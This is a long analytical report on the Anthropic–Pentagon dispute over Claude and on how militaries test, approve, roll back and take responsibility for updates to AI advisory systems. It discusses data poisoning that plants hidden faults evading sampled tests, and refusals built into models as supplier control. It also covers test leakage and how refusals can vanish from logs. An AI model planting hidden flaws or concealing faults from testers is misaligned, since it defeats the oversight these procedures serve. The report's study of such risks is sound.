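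The government then changed its argument. On March 17 Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risks in updates. By the summary judgment stage, the government was arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

That narrower fear is harder to dismiss, because testers see only a sample of a model's behaviour. If a hidden fault appears on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of missing it. In experiments, a few hundred corrupted documents planted a flaw in a model, which suggests that somebody with access to the training data could create such a fault. But any supplier's closed model carries the same risk. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models and said the difference was that it no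 longer trusted Anthropic. A department that distrusts an update can also decline it and keep the version it has already tested.

Open refusals are different from sabotage. Anthropic told the Pentagon which uses it opposed, so testers could try those uses and see what Claude did.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because the two designations rested on different laws. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in the California case. The statute before her covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that openly insisting on contract terms is neither sabotage nor subversion. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent the company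 the day after the designation, which said "we are very close here". Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse tasks manipulates its function, whatever the motive. He called such manipulation a "certainty" and accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", as quoted in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) from RedState, a partisan conservative outlet.

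Neither ruling supports the original claim about deployed models. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had abandoned that claim. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory issue updates.

The courts seem to differ on what Anthropic can enforce. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. They can both be right if they mean different versions of the model, since Anthropic can't change the one it has delivered but can train the next one to refuse more.

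The D.C. majority and Lin also interpret the same events differently. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The D.C. majority saw the dispute over that operation as a reason for the Pentagon to doubt that Claude would perform as expected. Lin stressed that Anthropic did nothing to stop this use and that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to it. On free speech, the D.C. majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, whereas Lin held that the Pentagon was punishing the company for its criticism.

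The majority has a practical point, because an unexpected refusal during an operation does the same harm whatever the supplier intended. But its reasoning could apply to almost any supplier, since they all train their models to refuse something. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. The law firm asks whether a logistics company that won't send unprotected staff into a war zone would now count as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could have avoided the refusals without putting other suppliers at this risk by declining to renew Anthropic's contract, though the department says that ordinary procurement rules don't deal well enough with Claude inside other contractors' products.

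The D.C. Circuit's decision may not be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted it would probably agree. For now, contractors have to follow the designation the D.C. Circuit upheld, while a permanent injunction blocks the other designation, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains.

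### OpenAI, Google and xAI

Hegseth's January order makes "any lawful use" the starting point for OpenAI, Google and xAI as well, though a supplier can still ask for more restrictions. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI announced its own classified deal within hours of the action against Anthropic. OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility and then, after a backlash, added guardrails on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

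In an internal memorandum that reached the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just replaced his company, so his opinion needs independent support. Even so, a buyer or an inspector should check whether a guardrail is a sentence in a contract or working software, and who can switch it off.

A clause on lawful use leaves open who may change the safety settings. If the supplier must loosen a filter whenever the ministry asks, the ministry controls the filters in practice, regardless of the supplier's published principles. If the supplier may refuse, it keeps some of the power that Hegseth said no company would have.

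The clause also leaves open who may refuse an update. When a supplier hosts the model and replaces it on its own schedule, the ministry doesn't choose when the model's behaviour changes. If the ministry has a static copy on a military network, it can keep the old version running. OpenAI, Google and xAI could therefore agree to the same wording on lawful use and still give the Pentagon quite different amounts of control. The OpenAI engineers whom a contract amendment allows into combatant commands could also influence settings informally, by advising staff every day.

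### Replacing Claude in Maven

By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude, including everything in Maven, according to Michael. Moving what people had built and learned around Claude is harder than swapping the models, which a source close to Palantir told Scientific American in March was simple.

Labels can be reused after a change of model, because the correct label for an object such as a fuel truck doesn't depend on the model. Test sets can also be reused, although a test designed to catch Claude's typical mistakes may miss those of its replacement. Tuned weights can't be transferred to the new model. Records of which drafts officers preferred are partly reusable. They can be used to teach another model that the staff like short summaries, but they contain no judgements on errors that only the new model makes.

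When a headquarters switches to a new model, it can keep its written instructions, but they may not have the same effect. If told not to speculate about enemy intentions, one model might leave out a paragraph of inference, another might keep it and mark it as uncertain, and a third might refuse the whole question. Staff would need to test the new model on past requests and rewrite the instruction until the answers were acceptable.

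Operators' knowledge of a model's weaknesses transfers worst of all to a new model. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the aircraft experiments on automation bias, told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of this bias early in the transition, because people would look for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

This could temporarily cancel out a real improvement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude got 10 of 500 daily summaries wrong and experienced staff caught seven, so three got through. The replacement gets only five wrong, but the staff don't yet know where to look and catch 30 percent of them, so on average 3.5 a day get through. A force could measure the real numbers by planting known errors in a sample of summaries before and after a switch.

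Michael was more positive, telling Vincent and other reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. This is an anecdote, without numbers, from the official who led the negotiations against Anthropic. He was also comparing newer models with whatever version of Claude the users had before. Users can also prefer a model because it is quick or agreeable. A fair comparison would put the same past questions to each model, hide the models' names, and have reviewers check the answers against the underlying reports.

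### Decision sovereignty

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) use the dispute to argue that a state should keep control of the decisions its AI supports, even when companies supply the models. They call this decision sovereignty and divide it into six elements. The last column of the table applies these elements to Claude Gov before the dispute, based mainly on the California ruling.

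| Element | Control over | Position with Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | Pentagon, except for the two excluded uses |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer gets each task | Probably the Pentagon and its platform contractors |
| Version | Replacement, pinning, rollback and timing of upgrades | Pentagon approved new versions, but only Anthropic could make them |
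| Constraint | Refusals, limits on use and when to escalate a case | Divided between Anthropic and the Pentagon |
| Audit | Logs, provenance and review | Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, and the model was a black box to the Pentagon |
| Action | Final approval of a recommendation | Pentagon |

On this reading, the Pentagon already had most of what Wei and Shu recommend, and the dispute was largely about constraint. The list is useful because two parties deadlocked over "control" might still agree on five of its six parts.

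Wei and Shu also describe ways a supplier can influence military decisions without any bad intent. It can build its policies into the model, change the model through updates, or gain bargaining power because it could withdraw. The supplier may also be the only one able to see the records a force needs to explain an answer. Finally, staff may adapt to the model. If officers stop asking questions that it refuses, the log will contain fewer refusals, and developers may wrongly conclude that the fault has gone away.

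As a remedy, Wei and Shu propose treating models as replaceable parts underneath a state-owned layer of software, which would route tasks, apply limits, keep logs and require human approval. They call their argument conceptual and report no experiment. They also promote their own framework, the Energetic Paradigm, but withhold its mechanisms as trade secrets, even though they criticize systems that outsiders can't audit.

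Maven shows how hard the state-owned layer would be to achieve. The Pentagon replaced Claude, but Palantir still owns the platform around the model. Even a state with all six elements can make terrible decisions. In the Minab strike, the outdated record came from the government's own databases.

### The costs of pinning and replaceable models

Version pinning keeps a model fixed until the force using it agrees to a change. Testers can finish measuring the model before it changes, and operators have time to learn its faults.

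Pinning also leaves those faults in place. In the example of the daily summaries, a headquarters' staff must catch about 150 additional wrong summaries for each month it keeps the old model. An analyst may spend that month teaching the system to recognise a new launcher and see no improvement, because corrections to the weights are held for the next version. A force can avoid this delay for new facts by pinning only the weights and continuing to update documents. Pinning also gives no protection against a fault that was in the model from the start.

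Being able to replace a model protects a force against a supplier that withdraws or changes its terms. Michael said that, apart from the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. But each model needs separate testing with the force's own instructions and documents. Suppose a headquarters uses a model for five tasks, tests each task with 200 cases, and needs three minutes to judge each answer. Testing one model takes 50 hours, and testing three takes 150. If each supplier releases four versions a year and the headquarters tests them all, testing takes 600 hours a year.

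For many headquarters, a pinned main model and a partly tested spare would be more realistic. Testing the spare on only the two most important tasks would add 20 hours per round, for a total of 70. Staff should also use the spare occasionally, because people who first use a model in an emergency won't know its weaknesses. Wei and Shu propose asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. A headquarters could find out by switching off its main model for a day during an exercise.

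### When a unit and headquarters disagree

Even if a supplier had no influence, people inside the armed forces would disagree about settings. For example, central policy might set a launcher detector's threshold at 0.6, while a unit under rocket fire wants 0.5 because a missed launcher could kill its soldiers. The unit knows its terrain and how many false alarms its analysts can handle. The central office can see results from many units and knows whether a similar change went badly elsewhere.

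It makes sense to let a unit make changes that mainly affect its own work and are easy to undo. The threshold meets both conditions, so the central office could set a permitted range, such as 0.4 to 0.7, and let the unit choose within it. Units should not control shared memory or model weights, because a mistake there affects everyone. They also should not be able to relax checks that protect civilians, because the unit would gain speed while people outside it bore most of the risk. One such check is a rule that somebody must look at a recent image before proposing a site as a target.

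A named official with operational experience should settle disputes beyond those limits. This official should belong to neither the unit nor the office that runs the system, and should be advised by a lawyer and a tester. The supplier should explain what the model can do but have no vote, though it could still decline to make a new version. A commander should always be free to stop using the system without asking anyone.

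In combat, a central decision about settings may come too late. The cautious choice also isn't always obvious, since a high threshold for reporting launchers means the software misses real ones. A commander could therefore be allowed to change certain settings for 72 hours, within the law and without altering the civilian safeguards. The software would log the change and the reason, restore the old setting when the 72 hours ended, and notify the official responsible for the central settings. If ten units in different places request the same exception, the central setting is probably wrong.

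## Testing, approving and reversing an update

Whoever has the authority to release a new version needs to know whether it is better than the old one and what it now gets wrong. Retraining a detector on a month of corrections may make it better at identifying fuel trucks but worse at something nobody was considering. Fine-tuning a language model on one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Developers and testers try to find such changes before users do.

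### A release, step by step

Suppose a unit uses version 3.2 of the launcher detector and the developers want to release 3.3. They first choose a cut-off date for the data, then save the exact images, labels, training code and threshold, and record a hash of each file so that investigators can later trace a fault to its source.

Before training, developers set some cases aside for testing. They should keep all images of the same object in either the training set or the test set, because a drone may have filmed one launcher in forty frames. If twenty of those frames go into training and twenty into the test, the detector can pass by recognising that particular launcher.

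Then they train version 3.3, preferably more than once. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, warns that several training runs on the same inputs can produce different models. If three training runs of 3.3 score 91, 92 and 93 percent, a one-point gain over 3.2 could be due to chance.

Testers run 3.2 and 3.3 on the reserved cases and compare the results case by case. If 3.3 does well, it enters a shadow trial, in which both versions run on the live feed but analysts see only 3.2's detections. If the versions disagree on 8 percent of a shift's 300 detections, a reviewer has 24 objects to examine, which takes 48 minutes at two minutes each. The live feed is a harder test than a clean data set. GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Officials Highlight ‘Problem-First’ Approach to AI Development* reports that Major Christopher Clark of the Marine Corps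 said systems developed on clean synthetic data often work poorly once deployed.

A shadow trial can't show how analysts will react to version 3.3, so it makes sense to give it to one unit first. The official who approves it should sign for a specific file, with its threshold, permitted uses, known faults and expiry date.

Auditors keep checking an update after its release. Suppose version 3.3 had an error rate of 8 percent in testing, and auditors recheck 100 random detections a day. The unit agrees beforehand to roll back on any day with 15 or more errors. If the error rate is still 8 percent, this rule will trigger a needless rollback about once in 80 days. If the rate has doubled to 16 percent, there is about a two-in-three chance that the rule will trigger a rollback on the first day.

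Restoring version 3.2's weights takes minutes if they are still installed, but it doesn't undo everything. Target lists made with 3.3 still contain its mistakes, and so do any notes it saved to a shared memory. The analysts' clicks from that period may also be poor training labels, because some analysts will have accepted 3.3's errors. The log has to record which version produced each output so that staff can find what needs rechecking.

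### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose 3.3 makes no errors on 300 independent test cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true error rate could therefore be as high as about 1 percent, or three errors in a shift with 300 detections. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases tested without an error. To lower it to 0.1 percent, testers would need about 3,000 error-free cases, and somebody would have to know the right answer to each one.

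The calculation is valid only if the cases are independent. Three hundred images of ten vehicles are closer to ten independent cases than to 300, and ten cases without an error give an upper bound of 26 percent on the error rate.

The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose five of the 300 cases are former military buildings that civilians now use, like the school in Minab. Getting all five right is still compatible with an error rate of up to 45 percent on such buildings.

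### Which thirty cases broke

Suppose that on a harder test, 3.2 gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and 3.3 gets 920. The improvement of 20 could have come about like this:

| | 3.3 right | 3.3 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| 3.2 wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 50 cases and broke 30. The totals would be the same if it had fixed 20 and broken none, or fixed 100 and broken 80.

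The case-by-case figures also show how much of the gain might be chance. If the two versions were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to be a fix as a break. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would then occur about 3 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 100 to 80 about 16 percent of the time. The same gain of 20 is therefore much weaker evidence of improvement when more cases have changed.

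Reviewers need to look at the 30 broken cases, which takes an hour at two minutes each. Suppose the 50 fixes are fuel trucks that 3.2 mislabelled as launchers, and the 30 breaks are launchers that 3.3 no longer marks. A unit under rocket fire should refuse this update despite its higher score, because the missed launchers are a greater danger to it than the false alarms. A force could also keep a list of schools, hospitals and similar sites, and block any release that breaks a case on the list until somebody has explained the error.

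Questions put to a language model often have no single right answer, so reviewers have to grade answers from the old and new versions without knowing which version wrote each one, as they would when choosing between two suppliers' models.

### How test sets decay

A test set can become outdated when the enemy adapts. Suppose version 3.2 finds 95 percent of uncovered launchers but only 50 percent of those under netting. The test set dates from spring, when no launchers had netting. By autumn the enemy has covered half of them, so version 3.2 finds 72.5 percent in the field but still scores 95 percent on the test. The developers train an update that finds 90 percent of uncovered launchers and 80 percent of covered ones. The update would find 85 percent in the field, but testers using the old set would see a drop from 95 to 90 percent and might reject it.

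Users' corrections can inflate a model's test score when the test includes near-duplicates of the corrected cases. For example, an analyst's correction to one video frame may go into training while the next frame of the same video is a test case. If 200 of 1,000 test cases have a near-duplicate in training, and the model gets all of those right and 85 percent of the others, it scores 88 percent, even though its accuracy on unfamiliar cases is 85 percent.

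Developers can also make a test less reliable without training on it, by using it to choose between versions. If they make 20 versions that are all 90 percent accurate and keep the one with the highest score on 1,000 cases, that version will score nearly 92 percent on average, assuming the versions make independent errors.

Civilian evidence on this last problem is somewhat reassuring. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs on which developers had tested models for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in much the same order. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder images and found little sign that overuse of the old test was to blame. A comparison of two versions may therefore be more reliable than either version's score, though this study did not test the models on deliberate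 attempts to fool them.

A test may be unreliable from the start if the same staff write both the training labels and the test answers. If they mistake one kind of truck for a launcher, and these trucks make up a tenth of the test cases, a model that has learned their mistake scores 100 percent, while a model that is right every time scores 90. If the same loose definition of a "Hamas operative" guided both Lavender's training and the later check of its selections, its reported 90 percent accuracy would have been unreliable for the same reason.

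The American manual deals with leakage by requiring an independent test set that shares no cases with the developers' data and that testers withhold from the developers. The set should contain unfamiliar conditions and grow over time. British rules require separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team to use the verification data. Separation doesn't help if both teams copy their answers from the same outdated database.

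These safeguards conflict with the need to examine broken cases. Once developers have seen the 30 images, they can train on them, so the images are no longer an independent test. Testers could withhold the images and describe the fault, such as "misses launchers beside trees", or hand the images over and find 30 new ones.

### American rules on retesting

The clearest American rule on learning applies to weapons. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to be tested again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning. The retest must show that the weapon still has its safety features and works as intended.

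The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including their functions that point out targets to an operator. It doesn't cover a detector that only marks images for an intelligence analyst. If developers put the same retrained model in a missile and in an analyst's software, the directive would require a retest only for the missile.

Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent military need (Breaking Defense, 2023). It is hard to tell how much these reviews have mattered. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required a review. After the Pentagon revised its policy in 2023, officials declined to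 discuss which weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

The latest public version of the directive appears to date from January 25, 2023. The president's deadline for updating it passed on September 3, 2026, but no revised text appears to have been published by November. Small Wars Journal reports that the directive will now get a yearly review. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or sped up fielding.

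For advisory systems, Manual 5000.101 is more relevant. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and no later edition appears to be public. It covers software tools as well as weapons, if they come through the Pentagon's acquisition system. A programme's test plans must explain when, how and how often its models are trained, and which regression tests follow to check that what worked before still works. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new testing after fielding, and testers must support monitoring and the ability to return to an earlier version.

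The manual doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because the Pentagon considered test procedures for them immature. It therefore covers an image detector trained on labels but not a language model on GenAI.mil. Other rules, such as those on cybersecurity approval, do apply to language models. But nearly two years later, language models still seem to have no equivalent manual, although they are the advisers with the most users. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is only advice, so a programme short of time can ignore it.

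It is also unclear who approves a routine retraining. A senior acquisition official decides whether a programme moves to its next stage, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation approves exceptions to the manual for programmes on an oversight list. But the manual doesn't appear to name an official who must approve each new set of weights.

### British rules and NATO's unfinished standard

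Britain's rules cover advisory systems explicitly. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, lists image recognition for surveillance and decision support for planning among the uses it covers. It exempts common office tools when their output carries little risk. A chatbot would probably be exempt when formatting a leave request but shouldn't be when drafting an operations order.

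When developers update an AI system, for example with new training data, they must test both new and existing behaviour to check whether the model has lost anything it had learned. Users must take part in testing after retraining. The ministry must also monitor a system's performance in use. The rules recommend, but don't require, that a subject expert check the output when it supports important or risky decisions. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of use until the right level of management has reviewed it.

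Who gives approval depends on the ethical risk that remains after safeguards. The highest risks go to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a department-wide body, while moderate and minor ones stay with the part of the ministry that runs the system. An update needs a new risk assessment only if a material change to scope or outputs suggests that the overall risk has changed. That requires judgment, and a team that wants to release an update quickly has a reason to call the change immaterial.

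The ministry's cover note calls the rules an "aiming point or ideal end state", so a team that can't meet them yet may instead work to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Each major part of the ministry has since appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Outsiders can't check how teams rate their risks because the part of the rules containing the risk-assessment toolkit is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a military AI ethics tool. The latest public edition of the rules' main part appears to be version 1.1, from November 2024. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one is due now.

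NATO has principles for the responsible use of AI, and its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been writing a certification standard. In February 2023 NATO said it aimed to finish the standard by the end of that year, but the British rules still described it as under development in November 2024. No finished standard appears to be public, and members approve updates under their own rules.

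| Rules | Advisory systems covered? | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No, unless part of a weapon system | Senior officials, for certain autonomous weapons |
| US Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Yes, except generative AI and reinforcement learning | Acquisition official for the programme; nobody named for each retraining |
| US testing guidebooks (2025) | Yes, as advice | Nobody |
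| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, except low-risk office tools | Depends on the remaining ethical risk |
| NATO principles | Yes, without a certification procedure | Each member |

### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the director of operational test and evaluation, saying some of its work was redundant. MIT Technology Review reported that the staff would shrink from 94 people to about 45. The armed services' own agencies run most operational tests, so the order mainly reduced the number of people who independently check test plans and results. These checks matter most when a programme is under pressure to release something.

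Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 increased the pressure by setting a target of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It treated slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Thirty days is long enough to run the 50-hour test of five headquarters tasks described earlier and a two-week shadow trial, if someone is free to run them, but too short to discover faults that appear only after months of use.

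Hegseth's memo of September 28, 2026 applied a similar approach to counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system. Officials are to give interim or time-limited approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. If an approving authority hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. The memo doesn't cover advisory systems in general. Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

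The services must not repeat a safety review of the same counter-drone system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the department's statement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This is reasonable for a radio jammer that another service has already checked. But retraining a detector can introduce new faults even when its name and interface stay the same. A similar rule for advisory systems should treat new weights as a new configuration.

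The Pentagon is also reorganising tests of autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says a joint task force is the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. Testers in such a task force would be close to the users, which helps them test systems under realistic conditions. But they would also work for an organisation whose job is to get those systems into service.

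### The price of waiting

Delaying an update can also cause errors, because the outdated model stays in use. Suppose a headquarters handles 900 detections a day, of which version 3.2 gets 90 wrong and version 3.3 is expected to get 72 wrong. If that estimate is right, keeping 3.2 in use during a ten-day trial would lead to 180 more errors than switching immediately.

The trial protects against bad updates. Suppose one update in twenty is bad, and that a bad update doubles the errors from 90 to 180 a day and would go unnoticed for ten days without a trial. Each bad update would then cause 900 additional errors if there were no trial.

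Expected cost of the trial: 0.95 × 180 = 171 errors

Expected benefit of the trial: 0.05 × 900 = 45 errors

With these invented numbers, the trial does more harm than good if all errors are equally serious. It is worthwhile only if an error from a bad update does at least 3.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one. For a tool that sorts supply requests, that seems unlikely, so the headquarters should release the update quickly and keep the old version ready. For a tool that nominates buildings for attack, a new kind of error could kill a hundred people before anyone notices it, so the trial is easy to justify.

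As with pinning, delaying new weights doesn't have to delay new facts. A force can release a verified change to a building's status within the hour and still hold a retrained model for ten days.

### Does learning reopen the legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States isn't, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews of weapons.

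Whether advisory systems fall under Article 36 is disputed. On a narrow reading they don't, because a ranked list does not itself injure anyone and a commander still has to choose a lawful target. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued for including decision-support systems, since they can shape decisions about the use of force. This broader reading is more convincing for software that nominates targets, but much less so for a program that forecasts fuel demand. If staff have 20 seconds to check each name the targeting software lists, the software and the routine around it amount to a way of fighting, and a lawyer should examine both.

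Britain partly avoids the dispute, because JSP 936 requires teams to seek legal advice at the start of every AI project it covers and at relevant stages afterwards. The American counter-drone memo, by contrast, speeds up legal reviews of weapons, generally to within ten days of lawyers getting the necessary information, and exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review.

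The treaty doesn't mention software that learns. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross says they should cover existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. By that standard, teaching the launcher detector to mark people would require a new review, but retraining it on more pictures of launchers normally wouldn't.

Many updates fall between those two. Lawyers should probably reopen their review if an update adds a type of target, moves the system to a region with different buildings or customs, brings in a new source of data, or raises the error rate above the one they relied on. They should also reopen it if people start checking the output less, even if the weights haven't changed. With batch updates, lawyers can ask these questions before each release. A continuously learning system has no separate releases, so lawyers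 would have to set limits in advance and require the system to stop learning when it reaches one.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Since December 2022, American law has let medical-device makers ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some future changes in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, assesses their risks, and explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new application, but changes outside the plan may need one.

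The FDA has cleared at least one military advisory system, APPRAISE-HRI, according to GovCIO Media & Research. The system runs on a medic's smartphone and estimates from heart rate and blood pressure whether a casualty is at high risk of haemorrhage. GovCIO doesn't mention a plan for future changes to it.

A similar plan for the launcher detector might allow retraining on new images from the same sensors, with the same classes and a threshold between 0.4 and 0.7. The new version would have to find at least as many launchers as the old one on the testers' withheld set, without introducing an error in any case on the list of schools and hospitals. A new class or sensor would need separate approval. Developers would know in advance what they had to show, and the approving official could concentrate on unusual changes.

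The medical comparison is weaker after an update is released. A hospital usually learns within hours whether a patient was bleeding, so the maker can check the update against what happened, but a military unit may never learn whether the object it bombed was a launcher. Launcher crews also disguise their launchers to avoid detection, which has no equivalent in detecting haemorrhages, so a range that was safe in March may not be safe in June.

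The FDA is also independent of the maker and the hospital. In an armed force, the same department may buy the system, use it and approve its updates, often in secret. A patient who is harmed may be able to complain or sue, while a family near a bombed building will probably never learn that an update contributed to the strike.

A military plan would therefore need stricter terms than a medical one. It could expire after 90 days, or sooner if analysts report that the enemy has changed its equipment or camouflage. Testers from outside the programme could keep the withheld cases. A small detector programme could check 300 new cases each quarter in two and a half hours, at 30 seconds each, but finding 300 cases with known answers would take far longer.

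## Who answers when learned advice causes harm

An official who approves an update is responsible for that one decision. If the updated system's advice later contributes to an attack on civilians, investigators also need to know who accepted the earlier advice it learned from, who turned those acceptances into training labels, and who relied on the updated system's advice.

### A bakery on the target list

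In an invented case, an advisory system ranks buildings by how likely they are to be rocket workshops. In March it gives 40 buildings a score of 0.5 because each has a hot roof and trucks visiting at night. Ten are workshops and 30 are bakeries, which run hot ovens and take deliveries before dawn. Busy analysts "accept" all ten workshops and 20 of the bakeries, by which they mean that each building deserves a closer look.

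The developers take "accept" to mean "workshop". The system can't tell the 40 buildings apart, so after retraining it gives each of them a score equal to the share labelled as workshops, which is 30/40, or 0.75. With correct labels, the score would have been 10/40, or 0.25. In June the new version gives 0.75 to a similar bakery in another town. Buildings that score above 0.6 go on the commander's list, so the bakery is included, although the old version would have left it off. An analyst spends four minutes on the file and passes it, the commander approves the strike, and it kills people queueing for bread.

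| Step | Who could have known | Who could have acted | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts accept 20 bakeries | Analysts, with a daytime image | Analysts or their shift leader | Clicks, time spent, evidence on screen |
| Developers label them "workshop" | Developers, by asking what "accept" meant | Head of the training team | The rule that turned clicks into labels |
| Retraining raises the score to 0.75 | Testers, if their test set included bakeries | Approving official | Case-by-case comparison of versions |
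| An analyst passes the new bakery | The analyst, with a daytime image | The analyst | Screen contents, model version, time spent |
| A commander approves the strike | The commander, by asking what supported the score | The commander | Target file and approval |

The developers had the easiest chance to prevent the deaths. A proper recheck of five of the 30 acceptances, chosen at random, would have had about a 1 in 565 chance of finding no bakery. The commander had the last chance to prevent the deaths but knew the least about where the error came from.

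### What the law requires

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a commander under rocket fire may check less than one who has a week. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but its own law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions. Lawyers judge the decision by what the commander knew or should have found out at the time.

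The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that commanders may use software to inform these decisions, but its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024) adds that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information. If the commander in the example had only the score and the analyst's approval of it, the commander's own approval was probably unlawful. It would have been easier to defend if a second, independent source had also pointed to a workshop.

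An unlawful attack is not always a crime. Under the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute, attacking civilians is a war crime if it is intentional. A commander who honestly believed the bakery was a workshop would usually have a defence, even if the belief was careless. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness as enough. A commander who knew half the list was wrong and approved it anyway might meet that standard.

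Command responsibility is a separate doctrine, and it fits this case badly. It holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Software is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't apply unless one of the analysts committed one.

State responsibility is simpler because a state answers for what its armed forces do, whoever made the mistake and whatever software they used. Getting a remedy is difficult. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. A US appeals court later dismissed a lawsuit by victims' families against the government and companies that helped make the ship's Aegis combat system, because American law bars such claims when they arise from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million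 without admitting legal liability.

Suppliers also have a defence outside combat. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from some claims over faulty designs. The defence applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The warning requirement gives suppliers a good reason to disclose faults. It is unclear how the test applies to a retrained model, since nobody specifies its weights in advance.

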